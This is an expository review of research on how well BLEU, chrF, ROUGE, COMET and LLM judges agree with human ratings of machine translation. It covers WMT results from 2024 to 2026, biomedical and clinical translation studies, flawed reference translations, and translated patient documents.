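BLEU's designers intended it to rank whole translation systems, and it may do that correctly even if it misses a single dangerous word. Researchers have tested it against human ratings for more than twenty years, mostly on news, speech and other general text. Their results depend heavily on which systems they compared and how they measured agreement.

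### The early correlations

Papineni and colleagues (2002) reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of people who knew only English, and 0.96 for people who also knew Chinese. Both correlations were based on only five data points, three machine systems and two human translators, which differed widely in quality.

A few widely spaced points can produce a very high correlation. Take five systems with invented scores:

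| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 82 | 28 |
| C | 84 | 31 |
| D | 86 | 29 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 across all five systems, but it drops to exactly 0 once E is removed. Pairwise accuracy is less misleading, but it also falls, from 70% to 50%. BLEU therefore would not help a developer choose between any of the four good systems, such as A and D.

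Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in their 2020 paper *Tangled up in BLEU* that outlier systems had inflated the correlations between metrics and human scores reported at WMT. The organisers now take precautions against this. In 2024 they left out a deliberately weak system whose average MQM penalty for English–German was 13.46 points, compared with 5.07 for the next worst system.

Ehud Reiter's 2018 review, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems during development, but not to judge individual texts, test scientific hypotheses, or score generated text other than translations.

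*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) measured how often metrics rank two translation systems in the same order as human raters. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU agreed with the raters about 75% of the time and the learned metric COMET about 83%. Kocmi and colleagues argued that relying on BLEU alone had led developers to release the wrong systems. The 2022 report on WMT's metrics task included the advice "Stop Using BLEU" in its title.

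### How WMT measured agreement in 2024

WMT's 2024 round compared 26 metrics on translations from English into German and Latin American Spanish, and from Japanese into Chinese. LLMs produced many of the translations. For each language pair, Freitag and colleagues measured how well each metric agreed with human judges on whole systems and on single segments, then averaged the six results with equal weight.

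The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy. For two systems, A and B, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value, which is near 0 if A is clearly better, near 1 if B is clearly better and near 0.5 if the ratings do not separate them. A second test does the same with the metric's scores. The metric's credit for that pair is:

Soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

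Suppose the human ratings clearly favour A, with p = 0.01. A metric that also clearly favours A, with p = 0.04, scores 0.97. One that only slightly favours A, with p = 0.40, scores 0.61, and one that clearly favours B, with p = 0.97, scores 0.04. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give the first two metrics the same score.

At segment level, the measure is accuracy, the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the metric ranks in the same order as the human rater. A tie counts as correct if the human ratings also tie. Most metrics rarely give two translations identical scores, so the organisers treat differences below a threshold as ties, choosing the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

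The organisers included two controls to show how well a metric can score without comparing the translation with the source or a reference. Both were neural networks trained on earlier human ratings. One received only the source text. The other received only the translation, so it could assess whether the text read well but not whether it was correct.

### What the 2024 results say about BLEU

BLEU came 23rd of the 26 metrics, with an average of 0.589, and chrF came 20th, with 0.608. The top three were MetaMetrics-MT, which combines several other metrics (0.725), MetricX-24-Hybrid (0.721) and XCOMET (0.719), and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The source-only control averaged 0.513.

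| Metric | System level: German | Spanish | Chinese | Segment level: German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.890 | 0.530 | 0.688 | 0.510 |
| Translation-only control | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.610 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.481 |
| chrF | 0.750 | 0.581 | 0.767 | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.436 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Source-only control | 0.406 | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |

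BLEU's average was 0.076 above the control, and the best metric's was 0.212 above it, so BLEU achieved a little over a third of the improvement that was possible with the metrics of the time. Its average does not mean that BLEU was right 59% of the time.

All of that improvement came from ranking systems. On single segments, BLEU beat the source-only control only in German, and by just 0.002. The control gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right only when the human ratings tie. Its score of 0.680 for Spanish means that 68% of the pairs had equal human ratings, as expected when many translations contain no marked errors. BLEU matched that figure because any metric can do so with a threshold wide enough to call every pair a tie. On these texts, BLEU scores for single segments were almost no help in telling which of two translations was better.

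When scoring whole systems, BLEU was clearly useful for German and Chinese, but for Spanish it did worse than the source-only control. The Spanish systems were very good, with average MQM penalties of about 1.5 points or less, and BLEU scores poorly reflected the small differences between them.

The translation-only control scored 0.650, well above BLEU, even though BLEU had a professional human translation to compare with. This counts against BLEU, but it also raises a question about the test, because a network given only the translation has nothing to check its meaning against and should not predict human ratings so well. Part of its success probably comes from features that go with good ratings, such as fluent wording, which a metric can learn without learning to detect mistranslation.

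The human ratings also had flaws. For speech, the German and Spanish raters compared the translations with automatic transcripts that contained errors, so they marked down human translators and one system that had worked from the correct words or the audio. The leading metrics were also trained on WMT ratings from earlier years, which may give them an advantage that shrinks on other kinds of text, including biomedical text. But Freitag and colleagues found a similar ranking of most metrics with a different set of human ratings covering nine language pairs.

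The 2024 figures cannot be compared with those of earlier years. In 2023, BLEU averaged 0.696 and chrF 0.694, but those averages covered ten results and included Pearson correlations, so the lower figure for 2024 does not mean that BLEU had become less accurate.

### How many BLEU points matter

Researchers often treat a gain of 0.5 BLEU points as real, and some assume readers would notice a gain of two points. To check both assumptions, WMT's organisers recorded the BLEU difference between every pair of systems and whether a significance test found a difference at the 5% level. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a significant result and found the BLEU difference at which that probability reached 80%.

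They did this once with significance tests on the BLEU scores themselves and once with tests on the human ratings. Lavie and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 14 language pairs together:

| Significant difference in | English–German, 2024 | English–Spanish, 2024 | Japanese–Chinese, 2024 | 14 language pairs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU scores | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Human ratings | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

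The first row covers only chance in the choice of test sentences. In 2024, one system had to lead another by 0.89 to 0.97 BLEU points for an 80% probability that the lead was statistically significant. That is nearly twice the customary 0.5.

The second row is more relevant to a buyer. In 2024, the required difference ranged from 1.4 to 11 points across the three language pairs, so no single rule would have worked for all of them. The figure of 11 is especially uncertain, because the precision of the Spanish curve's predictions ranged from 0% to 100% when the organisers refitted it with one system left out at a time. The 2025 figure comes from many more pairs of systems, and that year's method also took into account whether BLEU and the human raters favoured the same system. Precision that year was 86% to 92%.

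*Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a 2024 paper by Kocmi and colleagues, found that when two systems differ by 2.34 BLEU points, BLEU agrees with human raters about which is better 80% of the time. That figure is lower than 3.0 partly because BLEU and the raters only have to prefer the same system, even if the raters' preference is not statistically significant.

Suppose a hospital tests two translation products and they score 34 and 35 on BLEU. If these thresholds held for its leaflets, the one-point difference would probably be statistically significant, but it would be far too small to show that readers would prefer the second product. The organisers warn against using their figures in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

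### Why BLEU overtook learned metrics in 2025

A year after the learned metrics' clear win, some of them fell behind BLEU. These are the average results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares words by their embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
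| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.593 |
| Source-only control | – | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.351 |

LLM judges were the best at ranking systems. For single segments, YiSi-1 came first and chrF second, and BLEU ranked above COMET-22, MetricX-25 and both general-purpose LLMs in the table. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis.

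One cause is that some translation systems were trained to score well on learned metrics. A system trained this way can get a higher COMET score without a matching improvement in quality. When the organisers removed the systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU's barely changed, at 0.769. This brought COMET-22 level with BLEU, whereas in 2024 it was clearly ahead. Few developers now train their systems to raise BLEU, which makes it more useful as an independent check.

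The organisers had also changed the material, deliberately choosing difficult source texts, using longer passages, and covering many more languages. The translations varied more in quality, and large differences are easier for a simple metric to detect. People rated only the half of the passages that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This saved effort but may have favoured metrics that depend on differences in wording.

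LLM judges may have scored poorly on individual segments partly because of ties. In most of the 2025 language pairs, human raters used a scale from 0 to 100 and seldom gave two translations the same score, judging by the source-only control's result of 0.193. If an LLM judge gives both translations 85, it gets the pair wrong whenever the human scores differ. Freitag and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2024 for an LLM judge that ranked lower against scores of this kind.

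The change in BLEU's position was not caused by soft pairwise accuracy, which averages BLEU scores for single segments even though BLEU is not calculated that way for a whole test set. BLEU's system-level result was 0.770 with soft pairwise accuracy and 0.767 with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which avoids this problem.

BLEU's strong performance depended on good references. Human raters placed the reference alone in the top group in five language pairs, but around the middle in three others. In those three pairs, BLEU's system-level result was 0.151 lower on average, and chrF's was 0.152 lower. COMET-22's fell by only 0.043, while several LLM judges that used no reference did better on those pairs. English–Italian and English–Maasai had no reference, so there are no BLEU results for them.

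The 2025 data also contain a test of whether a metric can find unusable translations. Lavie and colleagues defined these as translations that a human rater scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each metric, they chose the threshold that found these translations best, as measured by F1:

| Target language | Second human rater | Claude 4 | BLEU | Source-only control |
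|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 80% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 18% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 86% | 73% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look high for every metric because more than half of the translations were unusable, so flagging every translation as unusable gives an F1 of about 76%. In Serbian, systems often wrote in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, which should have been easy to detect with BLEU, but its F1 was only 18%. These results give little reason to rely on BLEU for finding unusable passages.

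### The 2026 results

Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the official report of the latest round, presented in Budapest in October 2026, as *Findings of the WMT26 Shared Task on Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Systems*, by Lavie, Hanneman, Perrella and colleagues. Its subtitle is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, quotes results from that report for eight priority language pairs:

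| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | Overlap | 0.885 | 0.566 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly | LLM judge | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Learned | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |

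spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words instead of whole words. The quoted results do not include plain BLEU, but it was only 0.004 below spBLEU in 2024 and 0.011 below in 2025, so its 2026 average was probably close to 0.72.

The best LLM judges now lead on both whole systems and segments, although general-purpose LLMs were weak on segments in 2025. Their lead over chrF is only 0.034 for whole systems but 0.135 for segments. *Hy-MT3* describes all the LLM-based evaluators as clearly better than conventional metrics, but in its own table gemba-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3, ranks below chrF, COMET-22 and spBLEU.

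The segment-level figures use Pairwise Difference Pearson, a new measure that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch) introduced. For two translations of the same passage, it takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores, then correlates the two sets of differences. A metric now gains by giving a large difference to a pair that people rated far apart, as well as by ordering the pair correctly. Because the measure changed, chrF's 0.601 can't be compared with its 0.554 from 2025.

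WMT (2026) also changed its references, replacing translations written from scratch with corrected machine translations and pseudo-references. If the system behind a reference was also among the best, an overlap metric's bias towards that system's wording would happen to improve the metric's agreement with human raters. This may partly explain chrF's strong result, which might not hold for a hospital or court that scores systems against its own human translations.

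### How little evidence there is for ROUGE

These rounds provide no evidence of how well ROUGE works for translation. It was not among the 26 metrics in 2024 or the 48 in 2025, and it was not on WMT's list of planned baselines for 2026.

The main evidence for ROUGE-L dates from 2004. It had a slight advantage over smoothed BLEU-4 in *ORANGE*, and Lin and Och reported in a companion paper that it correlated well with human ratings of adequacy and fluency. The translation systems in these studies made far more obvious errors than current ones do, and a metric that can distinguish broken sentences from sound ones may not detect differences in quality between two fluent translations.

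More recent evidence comes from small, specialised studies. The Galen study, for example, was too small to show whether ROUGE-L or BLEU agreed better with the experts. WMT's estimates of how large a score difference must be for people to notice it cover BLEU and chrF but not ROUGE, so there is no comparable figure for judging whether people would notice a two-point ROUGE difference between translation systems.

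## How far BLEU agrees with human judges on biomedical text

Many learned metrics are trained on ratings of general text, so their lead over BLEU could shrink on medical writing. BLEU is not trained, so it cannot be weakened in this way. In a 2024 study, Zouhar and colleagues tested how much of the lead remains on biomedical text.

### 25,000 ratings of medical abstracts

The study reused translations of research abstracts that 21 systems had submitted to WMT's biomedical task in 2021. The translations cover 11 language directions: English to and from German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, plus Portuguese into English.

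The original references came from bilingual abstracts on the web. The researchers suspected that non-native speakers or translation software had written some of them, so they ordered new translations from professionals. A second group marked the errors in these, and a third group corrected them. Forty-six annotators with experience of medical text then used MQM to rate the systems' translations and the new references, about 25,000 segments in all. The same annotator rated every version of a given document.

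The errors differed from those in WMT's 2022 ratings of general text:

| | General text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with no error | 45% | 72% |
| Average MQM score of a faulty segment | −4.1 | −7.6 |
| Major or critical, as a share of all errors | 26% | 52% |
| Fluency, as a share of all errors | 47% | 66% |
| Accuracy, as a share of all errors | 44% | 18% |
| Terminology, as a share of all errors | 6% | 10% |

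Most biomedical segments had no errors, but the errors in the rest were more serious. Segments with errors averaged 2.1 each, and 8% of all errors were critical, or roughly one critical error for every 20 segments overall. Current systems probably do better than those of 2021.

Two-thirds of the errors were in fluency, which includes grammar and spelling. A metric could therefore agree fairly well with these ratings by detecting these errors, even if it missed a changed dose.

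### BLEU against the learned metrics

Zouhar and colleagues compared 15 metrics with the human ratings of single segments. This table gives Kendall's tau for ten of them. Prism uses a neural translation model to estimate how likely a translation is, and the version shown here needs only the source. GEMBA is an early LLM judge. The two COMET-DA versions were trained on direct assessment scores, and COMET-MQM-21 was trained on those scores and on MQM ratings.

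| Metric | General text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-DA-21 | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| COMET-DA-22 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Prism (source only) | 0.121 | 0.267 |
| COMET-MQM-21 | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| GEMBA | 0.280 | 0.159 |
| TER | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 |

BLEU came 14th of the 15 metrics on general text and eighth on biomedical text, where it overtook BLEURT and GEMBA. A hospital that chose a learned metric because it did well on news could therefore have ended up with one that was worse than BLEU on medical abstracts.

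But 0.213 is still a weak correlation. Ignoring ties, it means BLEU put about 61% of pairs of translated segments in the right order, compared with 64% for COMET-DA-21.

BLEU's weak agreement with human judges is partly due to the human ratings. Zouhar and colleagues report large differences between annotators. In WMT's 2023 data, Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators agreed on which segments were free of errors with an F1 of only 0.10, although those segments were mostly longer than the ones in the biomedical study.

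The two test sets contain different systems, languages and errors, and serious errors may be easier to detect, so we cannot conclude from the rise from 0.134 to 0.213 that BLEU works better on medical text. Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared each learned metric with the average tau of BLEU, chrF and TER on the same text. That average was 0.142 on general text and 0.168 on biomedical text, and COMET-DA-21's lead over it shrank from 0.167 to 0.116.

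The comparison assumes that overlap metrics work equally well in every field, because nobody has tuned them to a particular one. It also assumes that tau rises in proportion to a metric's real performance, so that subtracting one tau from another makes sense. The researchers warn that their conclusions may change if either assumption is wrong.

The paper's own results cast some doubt on the assumption about overlap metrics. BLEU's tau rose by 0.079 on biomedical text, while TER's fell by 0.040. COMET-DA-21's lead over BLEU therefore shrank from 0.175 to 0.071, but its lead over TER grew from 0.169 to 0.184. BLEURT and GEMBA declined relative to all three overlap metrics, so the evidence that they struggled with biomedical text is stronger than it is for COMET-DA-21.

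The study did not compare whole systems because too few had entered the biomedical task. A developer therefore can't use it to learn whether the better of two medical translation systems would get the higher BLEU score.

### What 1,000 medical ratings did for COMET

To find out why COMET did relatively worse on biomedical text, Zouhar and colleagues retrained it in stages on WMT's ratings. The gap was present from the first stage, and further training on general text did not widen it much. They also trained the language model inside COMET on extra medical text. This improved BERTScore, which can use the same language model, but not COMET, so the likely cause was COMET's training on ratings of general text.

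Adding medical ratings to COMET's training data helped a good deal. In tests on three language directions, its tau rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 biomedical ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, so the first 1,000 accounted for more than half of the gain. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) also reports that COMET agreed better with human judges on the researchers' own kinds of text after training on their ratings. An organisation that already pays reviewers to rate translations could use those ratings to train COMET, but not BLEU, which has no parameters to train.

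Learned metrics may also be less reliable in fields other than medicine. Merx and colleagues found that XCOMET-XL disagreed with an LLM judge in 21% to 50% of cases on conversation and social media, compared with about 10% on how-to texts and other formal web pages. They suspect that overly formal references explain part of the difference.

### Later tests on the same ratings

The metrics in the 2024 study date from 2023 or earlier, so GEMBA's poor result is weak evidence about current LLM judges. The best of these led WMT's 2026 ranking on general text. Two studies from 2025 tested newer methods against the biomedical ratings.

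Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, trained a version of COMET that needs no reference. After further training on biomedical ratings, its tau-b on the biomedical test set rose from 0.117 to 0.169. A version that also took another translation of the same source as input reached 0.177. The training and the scoring differ from those of the 2024 study, so these figures can't be compared with BLEU's 0.213.

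The average gap between COMET's scores and the human ones also fell, from 35.7 points out of 100 to 2.6. But a small average gap here is weak evidence that a metric can recognise the bad translations, because most of the translations had no errors and therefore a human score of 100. Going by the error figures in the 2024 study, a program that gave every translation 100 would be off by only about 2.1 points on average (28% of segments × 7.6 points).

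In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) had an LLM write questions about the English source and answer them twice, once from the source and once from the translation, machine-translated back into English. Answers that differ suggest a translation error. The method agreed with the biomedical ratings at least as well as learned metrics such as MetricX-QE did.

Both studies focused on methods that need no reference translation, so they provide no new result for BLEU. In the Galen study by Zainaldin and colleagues, COMET also agreed with experts more closely than BLEU did, but the study was too small to be conclusive. It is still unknown how BLEU compares with the LLM judges of 2026 on modern medical text.

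### Clinical cases, terms and concepts

ClinSpEn 2022, part of that year's WMT biomedical task, covered medical text other than research abstracts. It used 202 COVID-19 case reports, about 19,000 clinical terms and about 2,000 concepts from a biomedical ontology (a structured list of concepts). Systems translated the clinical terms from Spanish into English and the rest from English into Spanish.

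Han, Gladkoff and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Machine Translation of Clinical Text*, entered three systems and trained each on the same 250,000 pairs of medical segments. Marian was by far the smallest. WMT21fb was the largest and had not been trained on Spanish before. The organisers' platform gave these scores:

| Text | System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Marian | 38.2 | 0.627 | 0.634 | 0.424 |
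| | NLLB | 37.7 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| | WMT21fb | 34.3 | 0.593 | 0.587 | 0.345 |
| Terms | Marian | 26.9 | 0.672 | 0.589 | 0.979 |
| | NLLB | 28.6 | 0.671 | 0.587 | 1.029 |
| | WMT21fb | 24.4 | 0.670 | 0.584 | 0.858 |
| Concepts | Marian | 39.1 | 0.769 | 0.626 | 0.950 |
| | NLLB | 41.6 | 0.748 | 0.607 | 0.918 |
| | WMT21fb | 40.7 | 0.720 | 0.569 | 0.991 |

For the clinical cases, all four metrics ranked the systems in the same order. For the terms, NLLB scored highest on BLEU and COMET, while Marian scored highest on ROUGE-L and METEOR by about 0.001, a lead too small to mean much. For the concepts, NLLB scored highest on BLEU, Marian on ROUGE-L and METEOR, and WMT21fb on COMET.

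COMET's ranking of WMT21fb is the hardest to defend, because about 4% of the words in that model's Spanish output were Russian. The researchers had reused the model's instruction for translating into Russian. The Russian words had the right meaning, and Han and colleagues suspect that they counted towards the COMET score because COMET compares meanings across languages. A Spanish doctor could not read them. Such words earn nothing under BLEU, but WMT21fb still had a higher BLEU score than Marian on the concepts.

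Very short terms are a problem for BLEU. They contain no 4-grams, so only the longer entries determine its 4-gram precision. BLEU scores also depend on the settings. When the platform calculated BLEU with a second program, Marian scored 36.5 on the cases instead of 38.2, a difference nearly four times its lead over NLLB.

Han and colleagues then asked five people with backgrounds in translation, linguistics and biomedical research to evaluate the systems. Each checked 100 extracts from each system's case reports with HOPE, a method that subtracts points for errors according to their type and severity. A score of 1 means the text needs no editing. Marian averaged 0.80, NLLB 0.77 and WMT21fb 0.69. The evaluators' scores differed enough that the three systems' 80% confidence intervals overlapped, although nearly all the evaluators ranked WMT21fb last. Checking 100 extracts took about an hour.

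The expert ratings support less than Han and colleagues suggest, because the experts rated only the cases, where the metrics already agreed. The researchers reject BLEU partly because it scored NLLB higher on terms and concepts, but they have no expert ratings of those texts to show that BLEU was wrong. Some of the researchers also work for the company that invented HOPE.

### Errors in the reference translations

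All these comparisons rely on the reference being correct. Rios, Secară and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Analysis of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Systems and Reference Test Translations*, checked the references for medical abstracts in English and Romanian. Three experienced translators worked together through 75 segments from 12 abstracts in a WMT test set. They marked errors in the references and in the output of two versions of mBART, a multilingual translation model.

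The annotators found 157 errors in the references, spread over 66 of the 75 segments. There were 51 additions, 36 omissions and 21 mistranslations, and a few references had a wrong number or a word that doesn't exist in Romanian. The translations from the better version of mBART had 140 errors. The annotators counted every addition and omission as an error, but a translator may add or leave out information on purpose to suit the reader, so the lower count does not prove that the machine translated better than the humans.

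The researchers also asked the abstracts' authors where the Romanian versions came from, and four replied. One said a colleague had translated the abstract. Another had written the English and Romanian versions separately, so the Romanian was never meant to match the English sentence by sentence. The third said the publisher had arranged the translation without explaining how, and the fourth said the Romanian version had appeared on the publisher's website without the author's knowledge.

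An invented example shows how each kind of fault affects a perfect translation. Suppose that a system correctly writes "the patients received 5 mg of the drug every morning for two weeks", and that a correct reference would use exactly the same words:

| Fault in the reference | Reference's wording | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | identical | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong number | 50 mg | 0.76 | 0.92 |
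| Omission | stops after "every morning" | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Addition | adds "without any side effects" at the end | 0.74 | 0.87 |

When the reference leaves something out, a correct translation has extra words that match nothing, which lowers BLEU's precision. When the reference adds something, a correct translation is shorter than the reference, which triggers the brevity penalty. A translation identical to the reference, including a mistake such as a wrong dose of 50 mg, would score a perfect 1.

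Over a whole test set, the brevity penalty can be unaffected when an addition in one reference offsets an omission in another. Omissions in the references still lower precision. If every system is equally faithful to the source, they all lose about the same amount and their ranking may stay the same. The ranking is less reliable when one system was trained on text with the same faults as the references. BLEU's tau of 0.213 came from references that professionals had checked and corrected, so it may well be lower with the references in most medical test sets.

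Despite the faulty references, BLEU scored the better of the two mBART versions higher. Training on documents from the European Medicines Agency raised the model's score from 22.0 to 25.8. The number of errors the translators counted fell from 234 to 140, and critical errors fell from 120 to 59. But critical errors in a miscellaneous category of terminology mistakes rose from eight to 13. In one, the model translated "burst", meaning a burst of brain activity, with the Romanian word for a burn.

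Rios and colleagues also compared COMET, BERTScore and chrF with MQM scores for single segments. COMET agreed best with the MQM scores, although it had not been trained on medical text. It also uses the source text, which may make it somewhat less sensitive to a bad reference. The researchers left BLEU out of this test because they regard it as a score for whole test sets, so the study does not show how well BLEU agrees with experts on single segments.

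### Medicines-agency text in German and Romanian

Three years later, members of the same team tested a cheap way to improve LLM translations of European Medicines Agency documents. Rios, Plieseis and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy Matching and Sentence Embeddings for Few-shot Machine Translation*, added one or five earlier translations of similar sentences to the prompt. They found these either by word overlap or by comparing embeddings. Four LLMs translated 2,000 segments from English into German and Romanian, and people rated 100 segments per language from one of them, Tower+:

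| Examples in the prompt | German: BLEU | COMET | Human (0–100) | Romanian: BLEU | COMET | Human (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 0.867 | 84.1 | 45.4 | 0.906 | 86.8 |
| One, by word overlap | 72.7 | 0.903 | 93.9 | 69.3 | 0.927 | 89.2 |
| One, by embedding | 72.1 | 0.904 | 92.0 | 68.9 | 0.929 | 88.3 |
| Five, by word overlap | 78.3 | 0.914 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 0.932 | 91.3 |
| Five, by embedding | 77.0 | 0.912 | 95.5 | 71.8 | 0.933 | 90.0 |

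In German, the human ratings confirmed the gains in BLEU and COMET. Every prompt with examples scored significantly higher than the prompt without them. In Romanian, the average human ratings rose too, but only the prompt with five examples chosen by word overlap scored significantly higher than the one with none.

The size of the BLEU gains is misleading in both languages. One example chosen by word overlap raised the Romanian BLEU score by 24 points, but the human rating rose by only 2.3, which was not statistically significant. In WMT's 2025 data, a lead of about three BLEU points was enough to make a significant human preference likely. A larger sample might have confirmed the improvement in the Romanian human rating, but it would still be small compared with a 24-point rise in BLEU.

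The examples and the references came from the same collection of agency translations, so a model that sees how the agency translated a nearly identical sentence can reuse wording that is likely to match the reference. Consistent wording is useful in official documents, but it doesn't make a translation correct. The researchers tested only segments with at least five close matches in the collection, so documents with more original wording would probably gain less.

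This collection also had faulty references, many of them too long, too short or attached to the wrong source sentence. One had "calves" where the English had "cattle", though some of the systems translated the phrase correctly. The researchers therefore told the raters to rely on the source and their own experience as well as the reference. The raters were one German speaker and two Romanian speakers working together, all with translation experience but no specialist medical knowledge.

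Some faults passed from the examples into the translations. The English "can be submitted" became "must be submitted" in the Romanian, probably because four of the five examples contained "must". If the reference has the same fault as the examples, copying it raises the model's BLEU score.

Examples also corrected some errors, such as Tower+'s German translation of "potassium-sparing diuretics" as diuretics that provide potassium. But Tower+ replaced the insulin NovoRapid FlexTouch with Levemir FlexTouch in the German setting where it had its highest BLEU score, 78.3. The five examples named five different insulin products, including Levemir FlexTouch. The researchers call the error critical because the two insulins act for different lengths of time and have different instructions for use.

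## What studies of translated patient documents measured

A patient at home may have only a discharge sheet and nobody to ask about an odd sentence. Researchers have tested machine translations of such documents in two main ways. Some measure how much of a human translation reappears in the machine translation, and others ask translators or clinicians what could happen to a patient who followed the text.

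### Two consultation summaries

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, used the first method in a small pilot. A palliative care doctor wrote two fictitious documents. One was a plain-language summary for a patient with dementia who had recovered from a urinary infection, and the other was a letter between doctors about advanced leukaemia, full of abbreviations. Six tools translated both into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, except that DeepL did not yet offer Vietnamese. The researchers scored the 34 translations against professional ones. This table shows which tool had the highest score for each text:

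| Text | BLEU | chrF | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, simple | GPT-4o (0.654) | DeepL (0.516) | Google (0.340) |
| Arabic, complex | Google (0.679) | Google (0.591) | Google (0.499) |
| Chinese, simple | Gemma (0.523) | Gemma (0.439) | Gemma (0.568) |
| Chinese, complex | GPT-4o (0.266) | GPT-4o (0.287) | Gemma (0.339) |
| Vietnamese, simple | Google (0.772) | Google (0.618) | Google (0.591) |
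| Vietnamese, complex | Llama (0.744) | Google (0.625) | Google (0.574) |

BLEU, chrF and METEOR agreed on the best tool for only half of the texts. For the Chinese letter, GPT-4o ranked first of the six tools by BLEU and chrF but last by METEOR.

Li and colleagues concluded that conventional translation tools generally outscored LLMs on BLEU and chrF, while LLMs showed some strength on METEOR in Vietnamese and Chinese. Their figures only partly support this. The conventional tools clearly led on the Arabic letter, but LLMs had the highest BLEU and chrF scores for both Chinese texts, and Google Translate had the highest METEOR score for both Vietnamese texts.

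All six tools had higher METEOR scores on the complex Arabic text than on the simple one. The researchers suggest this may be because longer sentences give more clues to Arabic grammar. But the study used only one document of each kind, so the difference could just as well come from something particular to these two texts. The translation company had also started its Arabic reference from an AI draft, which may have raised the scores of tools that worded things like the draft.

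The Arabic scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on BLEU-4 but 0.32 on METEOR. A BLEU-4 of 0.65 normally means that at least 65% of the translation's words match the reference, so the METEOR score should be similar. The programs that calculated the two scores may have divided the text into words differently.

No clinician or translator reviewed the translations, and Li and colleagues say that the study does not assess clinical safety. They write that a high BLEU score means a translation has captured the medical terminology accurately, but later acknowledge that these metrics penalise a wrong dose no more than a change of style. The pilot shows that the choice of metric can determine which tool looks best.

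### Questionnaires for patients

In patient-reported outcome questionnaires, people rate their own symptoms, abilities or satisfaction. Drug trials combine answers from many countries, so every translation has to measure the same thing.

In *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate translated questions about the results of breast and facial surgery. They chose six languages in which official translations had appeared after January 2022, so that these were unlikely to be in the GPT models' training data. METEOR was the only metric, and GPT-4's average score ranged from 0.31 in Arabic to 0.91 in Dutch.

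These averages come from only 7 to 20 questions per language. All the questions in a section began with the same phrase, so one difference in its translation lowered all their scores. The researchers also used the default settings of a scoring program that looks up synonyms in English, so translations into other languages probably got little credit for synonyms.

The tools then translated every version back into English. The back-translation of GPT-4's version was closer to the original (0.81) than that of the human version (0.76). A literal translation is easier to reverse than one that changes the wording to keep the meaning, so the higher score does not show that GPT-4's translation was better. Lu and colleagues concluded that LLMs produce high-quality translations that can support human translators but should not replace them. METEOR scores alone do not establish that the translations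 are high quality.

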